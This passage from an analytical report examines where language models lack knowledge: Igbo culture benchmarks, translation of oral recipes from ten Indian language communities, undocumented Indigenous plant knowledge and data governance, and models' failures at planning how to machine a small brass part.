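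Elimination probably accounts for much of this difference. The order of the options also had some influence, since shuffling them significantly lowered the accuracy of four models. But a model may also recognize a correct explanation that it could not have produced, in which case it has encoded something about the custom but fails to recall it. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language", which goes a little further than their results. Showing the models the options without the question would help settle this, because a model that still picked the right one could not be relying on knowledge of the proverb.

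Asking in Igbo instead of English significantly lowered language quality for five of the eight models, but cultural accuracy did not change significantly for six, so most of the models already lacked the cultural knowledge in English. Llama 3 8B Lite averaged 3.03 points out of 8 in English, nearly all of them for language and fit, and zero in Igbo.

AfriqueQwen's results also suggest that a model can learn a language without learning the culture. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), the paper that introduced AfriqueQwen, reports that further training on African text raised a related Llama model's English-to-Igbo translation score from 19.4 to 40.8. But AfriqueQwen explained Igbo culture hardly any better than models without such training.

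Most of Llama 3.3 70B's drop to 46.1% came when the instruction was in Igbo, since the model scored 91.6% with the question in Igbo and the instruction in English. The drop is therefore weaker evidence about its cultural knowledge than it seems. A linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions, which Uzor and colleagues had kept unchanged.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose knowledge scores improved in Igbo. Its cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with an Igbo question and 0.78 with everything in Igbo. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. One proverb says that children hang their bags only as high as they can reach. The English version begins "It is the height that a child's hand gets to", and a model trained on the Igbo original may not recognize it in that form.

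### How firm the result is

The finding that knowledge did not get significantly worse in Igbo is weaker than it seems, because the English scores were so close to zero that they had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B, the one model whose accuracy fell significantly, dropped only from about 0.10 to zero. With 59 questions, a model that started lower could have fallen to zero without the drop being statistically significant. The low English scores, which don't depend on this comparison, are more informative.

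The scores depend on one person's judgment. Under the guidelines, the linguist had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and gave accuracy and depth the same score in every answer, so the two measures amount to one. Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models. Its scores for language quality closely matched the linguist's, but its average score for cultural accuracy was 0.57, compared with the linguist's 0.05. The linguist may have been strict, or Gemini may have missed errors because it lacked the knowledge to spot them. Uzor and colleagues plan to collect scores from a second native speaker, which would help decide between these explanations.

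*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with a larger set of questions and a stronger model. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about pictures, including about 500 in Igbo, each with an English version. On the Igbo set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right option 79.8% of the time in English and 79.4% in Igbo. When it had no options to choose from, it answered 36% correctly in English and 33% in Igbo. GPT-4o mini graded these open answers, but native speakers who regraded samples in eight languages found similar patterns.

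As in CAB-Igbo, scores dropped sharply without answer options but hardly differed between languages. The percentages are not comparable with those for CAB-Igbo explanations, because some errors may come from misreading the picture and the open questions asked for a word or short phrase. Tonja and colleagues also ran general tests that required little African knowledge. On translated exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% in English and 83% in African languages. That 11-point gap is much larger than the average of 2.4 points on the cultural multiple-choice questions. Language mattered more for weaker models. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 answered 12% of the open Igbo questions correctly in English and 6% in Igbo.

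### Knowledge learned in another language

A model can learn a fact from pages in one language and use it in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. A model trained on little Igbo text may therefore still have learned a lot about the Igbo, and about other subjects an Igbo speaker might ask about, from text in other languages.

Exam scores in Yoruba show how well a model can answer in one language using knowledge it learned in others. Anthropic reports its Claude models' scores in other languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Yoruba scores of 78.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 64.9% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. The late 2026 version gives 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two versions use different translated test sets, so the comparison is rough, but Claude Fable 5.2 clearly does almost as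 well in Yoruba as in English. The questions come from a general English-language exam collection. Claude can hardly have learned all those subjects from Yoruba pages, so it must have learned most of the material in other languages.

Transfer is less reliable for individual facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received further training on Persian text that never mentioned the entities in the test, so any knowledge of them it showed in Persian had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model with no relevant knowledge, which means that some facts transferred but most did not.

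The most direct challenge to Uzor and colleagues' reading comes from Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages, using questions about local culture and general questions that require no local knowledge. For each model, they estimated an ability score in English and in the local language. The chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus the difficulty of the question:

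P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On general questions, ability in the local language was on average 0.79 lower than in English, which means that the odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times higher in English. Zhang and colleagues treated this difference as a measure of how well a model handles the language. They then subtracted it from the difference on cultural questions:

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

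For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least text in the study, the result is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. The models did slightly worse on cultural questions in these languages than in English, but the drop was much smaller than their weak command of the languages would predict. The knowledge gap favored the local language in 98% of combinations of model and language. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which handle the languages best, usually did better on cultural questions in the local language even before the correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have cultural knowledge that their poor local-language scores don't reflect.

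This fits Gemini 2.0 Flash's improvement in Igbo, but it does not show that the other models knew Igbo culture. The subtraction measures which language gives better access to what a model knows. A fact the model doesn't know in either language adds nothing to the gap. The study also used only multiple-choice questions and included no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

Translation may also have inflated the knowledge gap. The general questions were first written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If models do a little worse on translated text, their scores will be lower on general questions in the local language and on cultural questions in English, and the subtraction used to calculate the gap adds these two effects together. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, which should have reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

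Other studies support the narrower point that a model's access to knowledge depends on the language of the question. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models generally answer questions about a culture better in its own language, unless they had little or no training text in that language. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), the language of a question also changes which cultural information a model uses. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that trying several languages improved factual recall in every model tested.

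Translating the questions into English would mostly improve the writing of the models in CAB-Igbo. Llama 3 8B Lite would produce readable sentences again, but its explanations would still be wrong, and Gemini 2.0 Flash would probably do worse. More reasoning may not help much. *CultureScope* (2025) found that deeper reasoning did not make up for missing cultural knowledge. Supplying the relevant facts in the prompt helped only when there were enough of them, and incomplete information could make answers worse. CAB-Igbo is a poor test of reasoning because the two GPT-OSS models had to fit their reasoning and open-ended answers into 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

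### Newer models on African languages

Most of the models in CAB-Igbo date from 2024 or 2025, and even Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini were smaller, cheaper models when they came out. Newer models handle African languages better, though they have improved more on some tasks than on others.

AI models have improved at recognizing grammar. In *AfriSUD* (2026), models labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on in nine African languages after seeing five examples. GPT-4o labeled 78.6% correctly, GPT-5.2 83.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7%.

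Translation has improved too, though much less from English into Yoruba. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) compared Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 on scientific text in six African languages. The average score rose by about 6.5 points for translation into English and 5.5 points for translation from English. For Yoruba, the score rose from 46.0 to 55.7 for translation into English, but only from 18.9 to 20.0 for translation into Yoruba. A model may therefore process a Yoruba speaker's scientific question well but answer it in poor Yoruba. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which used older models, also found translation into African languages to be the hardest of seven tasks. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

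A sizable gap between English and Igbo remained in fact-checking. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged claims about culture and news. Given the relevant evidence, it scored 97.5 in English, 84.2 in Igbo and 81.9 on average across ten African languages. Without the evidence, it scored 97.5 in English and 84.9 in Igbo. Because the evidence made almost no difference, it is hard to tell whether the model had trouble reading Igbo or relied on its own incomplete knowledge.

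None of these newer tests requires a model to explain a custom in its own words, and neither CAB-Igbo nor Afri-MCQA includes a frontier model from late 2026, so the progress on exam questions and grammar may not extend to Igbo culture. Speech is a further difficulty, because the Igbo pass on much of their knowledge orally. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.4% of Tonja and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly when given them as Igbo text, but only 56.5% when given them as Igbo recordings. With recordings in Nigerian-accented English, it answered 77.2% correctly.

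## Oral cooking knowledge from ten Indian language communities

In the villages of eastern India, people mostly learn to cook from relatives who explain and demonstrate, often in languages that few people write. A web corpus can therefore lack a dish that a whole district eats. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes in ten languages and tested how well language models could translate some of them. Most of the team worked at Karya, a company in Bengaluru that pays rural people to produce data for language technology.

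The name stands for Endangered Language Recipes, although the ten languages are not equally endangered. People speak Ho, Khortha, Sadri, Santhali and Mundari mainly in Jharkhand and Bihar, and Assamese, Meitei, Khasi, Bodo and Kaman Mishmi in the northeast. Assamese has millions of speakers and is the official language of a state, while Kaman Mishmi survives only in remote areas near the border.

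### Recording recipes by phone

The team began with about 30 Sadri-speaking women from three villages, none of whom had done digital work before. Each recorded one recipe, and the trial went well enough that the team extended it to the other nine languages. For each language, local organizations helped find a coordinator who spoke it natively and lived in the area. The coordinators recruited the participants, 368 women and 26 men in total. The team mainly looked for women because they had years of experience cooking for their families, could do the work at home and had few other ways to earn money.

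The phone app used icons and spoken instructions, and it stored recordings until the phone had a connection. Cooks photographed each stage, such as an ingredient before and after chopping, and added captions later by typing or speaking, so they didn't have to stop cooking to write. Karya paid $8.68 for each recipe that a coordinator approved. At that rate, the cooks received about $9,200 for the whole collection. Training and coordination were additional costs.

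The cooks could explain most of what they did when asked, so much of their knowledge was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. They often preferred to explain it aloud. Of the recipe steps, 64.5% have spoken narration and 83.4% have text. About one step in six has no text, and a project that accepted only written recipes would have missed those steps or had to persuade the cooks to type them.

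Some dishes need forest greens or wild fruits that people can gather only during the monsoon or in winter, so cooks could not record those dishes at other times of year. The team asked participants to describe seasonal variants and substitutes. Some communities were suspicious of the project and hesitated to share traditional knowledge. Coordinators explained its aims in familiar terms and told people how much they would earn and what would happen to the recordings.

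Many local ingredients have no standard spelling, and some participants wrote in Latin letters where translation software expects Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The team let people write as they liked, so the recipes show how they actually write. But this kind of text is hard to search, and a language filter like FineWeb-2's might well reject it.

Setting fair pay was difficult. A flat rate undervalued elaborate dishes that took much more work, but Joshi and colleagues did not want to dismiss simple dishes, which were just as authentic. They kept the flat rate and asked for at least five to seven steps in the instructions.

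The recruitment rules probably left out some of the most knowledgeable cooks. Coordinators looked for people aged 15 to 45 who could read and write their language and had access to a smartphone. This excluded cooks over 45, who may remember dishes that their children no longer make, and people who can't read, even though the app could accommodate them.

Joshi and colleagues do not report searching the web for the recipes, so it is unclear how many were missing from it. One recipe, for drumstick (the long pod of the moringa tree) fried with turmeric, onion and tomato, is similar to dishes made in much of India. Some tribal cooking is already online, such as the recipes that chefs from four Indian tribes have shared through IDR, an Indian website about social development.

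### Translating the recipes into English

Native speakers translated three recipes from each language into English, giving the team 30 recipes for testing models. The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Conventional translation programs were a poor alternative because they did not support most of the languages and did worse than expected on Assamese.

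Each model translated the recipes both with a short request alone and with a longer prompt that added background on the language and its speakers, sample translations, and advice on preserving recipe structure and cultural terms. The paper prints the longer prompt for Sadri, which mentions, for example, that people collect a certain kind of ant in season as a delicacy. The prompt also instructs the model to say when it is unsure.

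Other language models then compared the results with the human translations. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for preserved meaning, fluency, ease of understanding and cultural appropriateness.

Without background, average scores were so low that Joshi and colleagues considered the translations largely unusable. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 1.0, the lowest possible score, without background and 4.0 or higher with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average in both conditions. With background, its scores for fluency and ease of understanding were nearly perfect in Santhali and Meitei. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout came next and also improved considerably.

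Nearly all the models scored higher for fluency and ease of understanding than for meaning and cultural appropriateness. Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood". A reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell that the recipe is wrong. In the worst cases, mainly in Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, the models generated entirely different recipes, such as instructions for cooking mushrooms or ordinary meat instead of silkworms.

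The models did better in Khortha and Sadri than in Kaman Mishmi, Bodo, Ho, Santhali and Mundari, where most models failed almost completely. This is probably because Khortha and Sadri are related to Hindi and share much of its vocabulary, while the other five belong to different language families from Hindi. A model that has learned Hindi can interpret much of a Sadri recipe even if its training data included hardly any Sadri.

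The table gives one example of what background information did and did not fix. It compares a native speaker's translation of the dish and the tools with two translations by Gemini.

| | Native speaker | Gemini without background | Gemini with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | Star fruit and fish | Bamboo shoot and fish | Star fruit and fish |
| Cooking | Wok, lid | Pan, gas stove | Large pot |
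| Stirring and serving | Ladle | Ladle, spatula | Stirring spoon |
| Grinding | Mortar and pestle | None | Mortar and pestle |
| Cutting | Knife | Knife, cutting board | Knife, cleaver, chopping board |
| Containers | Bowl, vegetable basket | Bowl | Bowl |

When given background information, Gemini corrected the fruit and restored the mortar and pestle. But it added a cleaver and kept the chopping board, which Joshi and colleagues say is almost never used in indigenous kitchens.

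The printed background mentions neither star fruit nor a mortar. If the background for this recipe was similar, Gemini must already have been able to translate both terms but failed to recall the translations when given only a short request. Gemini might also have got them right on a second try without any background, and a single pair of translations can't rule that out.

The test also used only three recipes per language, so one unusual dish could change a language's result considerably. The paper is inconsistent about which models did the scoring. One passage names Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also being tested, and another names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with people checking a sample of the scores. In either case, a Google model helped score a test on which a Google model did best. The judges could compare each answer with a human translation, so they did not need to know Ho or Bodo, but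 the scores may still have favored the style of a related model.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably translate better. More importantly, the experiment tested translation, so it can't distinguish gaps in language from gaps in cultural knowledge, which the Igbo tests showed can be separate. A model that mistranslates silkworms as mushrooms may lack only the Bodo word, and might describe Bodo silkworm dishes correctly if asked in English. Joshi and colleagues suggest asking models direct questions about the culture as a next step.

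### How common things replace rare ones

The errors make more sense in light of a rule that older statistical translation programs used to choose between possible translations:

P(English word | original word) ∝ P(original word | English word) × P(English word)

The first factor on the right measures how well the English word matches the original. The second measures how likely the English word is in that position, regardless of the original. If a program has learned the original word, the first factor rules out nearly every wrong translation. Otherwise, the first factor is about the same for every candidate, so the program picks the word that is most common in similar English sentences.

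This rule describes many of language models' errors well, though the models don't apply it explicitly. English lists of kitchen tools often include a cutting board, so a model that can't identify all the tools in the original is likely to add one, and the result sounds right for the same reason.

Joshi and colleagues see this as a bias toward Western cooking. That fits the chopping board but not the bamboo shoot, because fish with bamboo shoot is a familiar combination in northeastern India. Gemini seems to have replaced an ingredient it couldn't identify with one common in the region, which suggests that the model had some information about the local food.

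The replacement can also come from a larger neighboring language. The models repeatedly translated "jhingi" as prawns or shrimp. The word means ridge gourd in much of eastern India, but it closely resembles "jhinga", the Hindi word for prawn. Similarity to Hindi probably helped the models with Sadri and Khortha overall, but it can mislead them when similar words have different meanings.

The machine translation of the drumstick recipe, which was in Ho, had different errors. The cook had picked the pods from a tree and learned the dish from a grandfather. The translation called the dish "Sujani" and described a vegetable curry. It listed soap nuts for washing among the ingredients, along with an instruction to wait for the elderly to wake up. A note at the end said that "sujani" appeared to be a local term for certain vegetables or greens. This gave the reader some warning about that word,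 but not about the rest of the recipe, which was also unreliable.

More text in Indian languages would not necessarily prevent such errors. In *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) write that most language models learn from translations of English datasets, which were collected mainly in cities. They add that the training text is mostly in formal language, which can differ greatly from everyday speech. A model could therefore learn a lot of written Kannada or Hindi without learning the words people use in a village kitchen.

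### Dennison's argument about oral knowledge

Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies responsible AI at Cornell University, makes a much broader argument in *Holes in the web*, the Aeon essay discussed earlier for its figures on Hindi and Tamil. He says that AI lacks much of the knowledge that communities pass on by word of mouth, and that people will lose touch with this knowledge as they rely on AI for answers.

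The main example is water management in Bengaluru. The city once depended on a chain of connected lakes. The Neeruganti community controlled the flow between them and shared out the water. They removed silt, cleared the channels that fed the lakes and planted vegetation to prevent erosion. They also advised farmers on what to grow, depending on the rains.

Distant dams and private wells later replaced much of this system, and developers built over some of the lakes. Many Neerugantis found other work. Bengaluru now floods in some months and runs short of water in others. People restoring the lakes often ask Neeruganti elders for advice. Dennison says the elders' knowledge is unwritten and mostly absent from digital sources.

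The example shows why such knowledge matters, but Dennison did not test any model on it, writing only that it would be surprising if Khanmigo, an AI tutor used in the state's schools, had the elders' insights. That is a reasonable guess, at least for details such as how to manage the flow between two particular lakes. A model could learn the general outline of the Neerugantis' work from Dennison's essay.

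Dennison also argues that language models exaggerate whatever is already common. Suppose that 60% of the texts about favorite foods mention pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biryani. If asked 100 times to name a favorite food, a model may answer "pizza" more than 60 times and hardly ever mention biryani. In basic training, a model does best if its probabilities match the actual proportions, here 60, 30 and 10, so the essay is not quite right to attribute the exaggeration to training models to predict the most probable next word. The exaggeration can come later, when the software always picks the most probable word or when developers train the model further on answers that people prefer. Developers can change both, so this is a different problem from missing text.

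Developers can also leave knowledge out deliberately. Dennison spoke to a senior leader at a project whose chatbot advises more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mostly on government advice and material from development organizations. The leader acknowledged that it leaves out local practices that may work but do not appear in the research literature. An answer based on a recognized source is easier to defend if the advice turns out badly.

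### Medicinal uses known in one language

Dennison cites a 2021 paper by the ecologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte as evidence that local knowledge is tied to local languages. The essay reports the paper's main result correctly. The paper covers 12,495 medicinal uses of plants and finds that over 75% of them are known in only one language. The uses involve 3,597 species and speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*.

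The share was 73% in North America, 91% in northwest Amazonia and 84% in New Guinea, according to a Guardian article quoted in Language Hat's *Knowledge of Medicinal Plants at Risk*. Public Health Post's *When Language is Lost* shows that one use in North America appeared in 30 languages, but nearly all the others in fewer than five.

However, a plant use counts as "known in only one language" when the available records mention it for speakers of only one language. Their neighbors may use the plant the same way without any researcher having recorded it, so patchy records make knowledge look more unique than it is.

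The paper is also weak evidence that the knowledge is missing from text, because Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* describes the uses the paper counted as documented. A researcher may have written down a use that only one community knows. Models may still be unable to recall a use found in a single specialist book, because it appears so rarely in text, but that is a different problem from the use never having been written down.

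Scholars have recorded a great deal of such knowledge, but very unevenly. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) compiles 90,536 reports of how people in Amazonia use plants, from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. The reports cover 5,796 native species, about twice as many as previous reviews had found. They link 74% of the uses to only one culture each. But five cultures account for 47% of the reports, and about half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups do not appear in the literature.

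The reports also cover medicinal uses (33,245) more often than plants that people eat (12,333). Cooking may therefore be less well documented than healing, at least in Amazonia. And a report that people eat a plant is much less informative than a recipe, which also explains how to prepare it.

Cámara-Leret and colleagues estimate that losing the threatened languages would reduce the recorded pool of Amazonian plant knowledge by 26%. The estimate assumes that knowledge disappears with the language, which they describe as a worst case. One commenter on Language Hat doubts that people in central Italy forgot their medicinal plants when they switched from Etruscan to Latin, since parents could have taught their children about the plants in Latin.

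*Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students who were better at their indigenous language also knew more about birds and the uses of plants. Most local names for plants and animals have no established translation, which makes the knowledge harder to pass on in another language. But the paper notes that a community can lose such knowledge even while its language remains healthy.

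*Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) found signs that practice disappears before language in southern Italian villages where older people still use some words from a minority dialect. It reports that people first stopped gathering the plants, then forgot how to prepare them, and remembered the names longest. A dictionary or word list could therefore preserve many plant names after people have forgotten how to use the plants, and a model trained on it would learn little beyond the names.

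### Untested remedies and community control

Oral knowledge, like written knowledge, can be wrong. Dennison describes how a tumor on their father's tongue disappeared after he skipped surgery and took a herbal remedy. Dennison still doubts that the remedy was responsible, and a single recovery can't show that it was. However, *Medical ethnobotany* lists the malaria drugs quinine and artemisinin among the important medicines that come from plants.

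Researchers would have to test traditional remedies to find out which work, and funding for this can be hard to find. SEVA, an Indian non-profit, has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal care. Its founder told Dennison that funders question whether the practices are scientifically valid, while universities see little reason to test them and some suggest that SEVA pay for the tests. SEVA can't afford this without funding.

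A record can avoid part of this problem by stating who uses a plant and for what, without claiming that it works. Models would need to keep that distinction in their answers. Recipes are easier because the cooks are the authorities on how their community makes a dish, but safety can still matter when an ingredient is poisonous unless properly prepared.

Some communities do not want outsiders to collect their knowledge, or want to decide how outsiders use it. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, refused corporate offers to buy its language recordings and wrote its own license to govern their use. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids unauthorized data mining. It once demanded the deletion of data that someone had improperly extracted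 and placed in AI repositories.

Two sets of principles support such decisions. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The older OCAP principles assert that First Nations in Canada have the right to own, control, access and possess their data. Under either set, a text's presence on the public web does not settle whether a developer should use it.

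Azin and colleagues tried to apply these principles to text that was already public. They searched 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, for passages that describe or refer to Indigenous knowledge. Inuit partners helped define the search categories, and one of their priorities was proper credit, for example for an elder who develops a new word. The team stored keywords from the results in a database for experts and communities to review, and aimed to build a chatbot on the approved material. Much of the relevant knowledge was therefore already in writing, but outsiders had often recorded it, and they may have left out context or failed to credit the people who explained it to them.

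The recipe project asked each participant for consent and paid each one. This does not fully settle the question of community control, because a traditional recipe rarely belongs to one cook, and a neighbor may object to its publication. The risk is probably small for an everyday curry but would be greater for a ceremonial dish or a medicinal preparation.

The terms for using the recipes give contributors some protection. According to the page for Karya's *ELR-1000* dataset, users must share their contact details and may use the recipes only for noncommercial purposes. Companies that want to use them commercially must contact Karya, which promises to distribute the profits to the contributors as royalties. These terms keep the recipes out of commercial training data unless a developer agrees to pay, so commercial models may keep making these mistakes even though the recipes have been digitized.

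## Planning how to machine a brass part

Machinists cut metal and plastic parts to exact sizes and, like the cooks in the recipe project, learn much of their work in person from others. They often use CNC (computer numerical control) machines, which follow a program of tool movements. The president of an aircraft parts manufacturer told Fortune (2025) that programming a machine for one part can take from an hour and a half to a full day.

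In April 2025, Adam Karvonen reported in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* on a test of whether language models could plan how to machine a brass part. Karvonen, an AI researcher who once machined prototype rocket engine parts, had been giving new models the same task since the release of GPT-4, and all of them failed.

### The part and the machines

The part is a brass rod about two inches long and 3/16 of an inch (4.8 mm) thick. It has fine screw threads and a wider section that forms a shoulder. Near one end, it has two flat faces on opposite sides and some threaded holes. Near the other end, a hole runs through the rod from side to side. Karvonen showed each model the part, gave its dimensions and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a lathe and a mill.

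A lathe spins the workpiece against a tool that doesn't spin, which produces round shapes. A mill holds the workpiece still and moves a spinning cutter through it, which produces flat faces, slots and holes.

A machinist would start with a length of brass bar, called stock, and grip it in the lathe with a collet, a sleeve that tightens around the bar. The first cuts bring the bar to the right diameters and form the threads. The machinist then cuts most of the way through the bar and breaks the part off by hand, because letting it drop from the machine may damage its threads.

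On the mill, the machinist has to clamp the part more than once because a clamp always covers some of the surface. Before drilling into the curved side, the machinist makes a small dimple with a short, stiff spot drill, which keeps the thin drill that follows from sliding off center. Karvonen says most machinists in a typical prototype shop would consider the job routine.

### Errors of seeing and of physical reasoning

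Most of the models could not describe the part correctly. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1-Pro missed the flat faces or the holes, and some described a hole along the length of the rod that the part doesn't have. Their plans were therefore useless, and we can learn little from them about whether the models could have planned how to machine the right part.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features without inventing others in about one attempt in four. It always missed the small rounded corners of the flat faces, which determine what size of cutter will fit. Karvonen could therefore look in its plans for errors not caused by poor vision, and found many. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because Karvonen did not sort the errors by what would have prevented them.

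| Step in Gemini's plans | Why it fails | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the thin rod with standard techniques | The rod bends and vibrates | A common rule of thumb, plus a trick that mentors teach |
| Clamp one end in a block, then rotate the block to drill that end | The block still covers the spot | Picturing the setup |
| Cut a square shoulder right beside the collet with a standard turning tool | The tool cannot reach into the corner | Picturing the tool |
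| Use a standard spot drill near the shoulder | The drill hits the shoulder first | Checking the clearance |
| Treat spot drilling as optional | The thin drill slides off center | Standard advice |
| Measure the second operation from the raw end of the bar | The raw end is not an accurate reference | Standard advice |
| Let the finished part drop | The threads may be damaged | Experience with fragile parts |

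These findings depend on one person's judgment of one part. Karvonen did not use a scoring scheme or report how often each error occurred, and nobody tried to make the part from Gemini's plans. But several of the errors are easy to check without machining anything, because a drill can't reach a spot that a steel block covers.

### Why the thin rod bends

The first error in the table shows how a plan can follow good general advice and still fail. When a lathe tool cuts a rod that is held at one end, it also pushes the rod sideways. A standard formula from mechanics gives the distance the rod bends:

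bend = force × length³ / (3 × E × I), where I = π × diameter⁴ / 64

E is the stiffness of the material, and length is the distance from the collet to the tool. Doubling the length makes the rod bend eight times as far, and halving the diameter makes it bend sixteen times as far. A common rule of thumb is to take special care when the length is more than three times the diameter. Here it is more than ten times the diameter, so the rod bends at least 37 times as far as a rod of the same diameter at the three-to-one limit.

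A rod that bends away from the tool comes out too thick, especially at the free end. It may also spring back and vibrate against the tool, leaving a rough surface. Machinists call this vibration chatter. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the dimensions but did not mention either problem until Karvonen asked about chatter.

It then recommended a tailstock, which supports the free end of the workpiece by pressing a point into it. This is common advice for long parts and works on many of them, but the end of this rod has very little room for the point, and the pressure can make soft brass bow.

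Taking several light cuts, another usual remedy, doesn't solve the problem either. A light cut pushes less, but after the first few cuts the bar is thin and unsupported for the remaining ones.

Karvonen learned a solution from mentors that seems to contradict the usual advice. The machinist starts with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick, four times the final diameter, and cuts it to that diameter in a single deep pass. The tool starts at the free end and moves toward the collet, so the metal between the tool and the collet is still at full thickness. At the same distance from the collet, the tool would have to push 256 times as hard (4⁴) to bend the thick bar as far as the thin one. Two inches of the thick bar is also less than three times its diameter, which is within the rule of thumb. Even so, Karvonen expected to need some trial and error with this part.

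### Later tests with newer models

A more systematic test used two simple parts that can be made entirely on a lathe. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy describes a weekend project by a mechanical engineer who co-founded Amodo. Judging by the models it names, including Claude Opus 4.6, the test dates from the first half of 2026.

Each model received an engineering drawing and had to list the lathe operations in a fixed format, including the tools, the stock and the start and end of each cut. Software then checked the plan against 30 to 50 requirements for each part, such as making rough cuts before finishing cuts.

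A single mistake often ruins every later step, so Andy considers most plans that score below 100% to be failures. If a plan has to meet 40 requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, about 13% of its plans will be perfect (0.95⁴⁰). At 98%, about 45% will be. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which makes perfect plans somewhat more common than this, but a model can have most of the knowledge it needs and still rarely produce a usable plan.

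The models sometimes planned the first part successfully. None produced a fully working plan for the more complex second part, and many of their answers could not be scored. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially prone to getting lost in long reasoning.

The models usually put the operations in the right order and got most dimensions right. Andy also offered them a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting off the part, which is too little. None of the models ever chose it.

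However, they sometimes chose an ordinary cutting tool when the job needed a grooving tool, much as Gemini had in 2025. They also left out steps that they had used correctly elsewhere, such as adding the tailstock. The tailstock was the right choice for these parts, so the test gave credit for the same standard advice that fails on Karvonen's thin rod.

The strongest recent result comes from *MillBill* (November 2026), a paper on an AI system for programming mills. For comparison, *MillBill* also gave other models exact 3D files of 100 parts and let them write and run their own code. The models had to produce the complete program of tool movements, which is much more than a written plan, and 90 of the parts had to be cut from more than one side. In simulated cutting, an average of 94.3% of the surface was within 0.1 mm of the design with GPT-6 Astra's programs, and 83.0% with Claude Opus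 5.5's.

These are averages over surface area and don't show how many parts were usable. GPT-6 Astra's programs cut too deep on 1.5% of the surface, and such damage can't be repaired. The simulation also left out clamps, bending, vibration and tool wear, so a program that would bend Karvonen's rod badly in a real lathe could get a perfect score.

### Which failures from 2025 remain

The clearest improvements are that models now identify more of a part's features, can order the steps of a simple lathe job, and can choose stock that is long enough to hold. They also don't need to rely on vision if they receive an exact 3D file.

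OpenAI's o3, which came out a few days after Karvonen's report, did identify chatter as likely in the thin rod. But it also proposed gripping 2.2 inches of the bar in the collet and then trimming the part to 2 inches, which would put the cut inside the collet. Karvonen tried the task again on several models in 2026 and saw little or no progress in spatial or mechanical reasoning, even with Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's V4 preview was better than Claude at visually interpreting the part, but its plan was to stand the rod upright and drill into its end, although the hole goes through the side.

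It is not clear that models have stopped proposing impossible clamping, choosing poor tools or overlooking bending. Andy's test required no milling, and the MillBill simulation ignored clamps and bending, so neither contradicts Karvonen on these points. Future success on this rod would be hard to interpret, because a model that recommends the single deep pass may have learned only that answer from Karvonen's explanation on the public web.

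### Missing text and three other explanations

Karvonen thinks the obvious cause is a lack of data. Programmers produce code and a record of every change to it, so much of their work exists as text even if they never explain it. Machinists produce metal parts, so they would have to write down their decisions separately. They have no need to keep those decisions secret or to publish them, and showing an apprentice is faster than writing.

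The single deep pass fits this explanation well. A machinist can describe it in one sentence, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms, but it contradicts the usual guidelines and people mostly learn it from mentors. Several other errors fit much less well, because missing text can't explain why a model fails to use a widely available rule. The three-to-one rule and the need for a spot drill on a curved surface are both common knowledge among machinists. Karvonen found that the models readily repeated textbook advice, such as recommended cutting speeds, while getting important practical details wrong.

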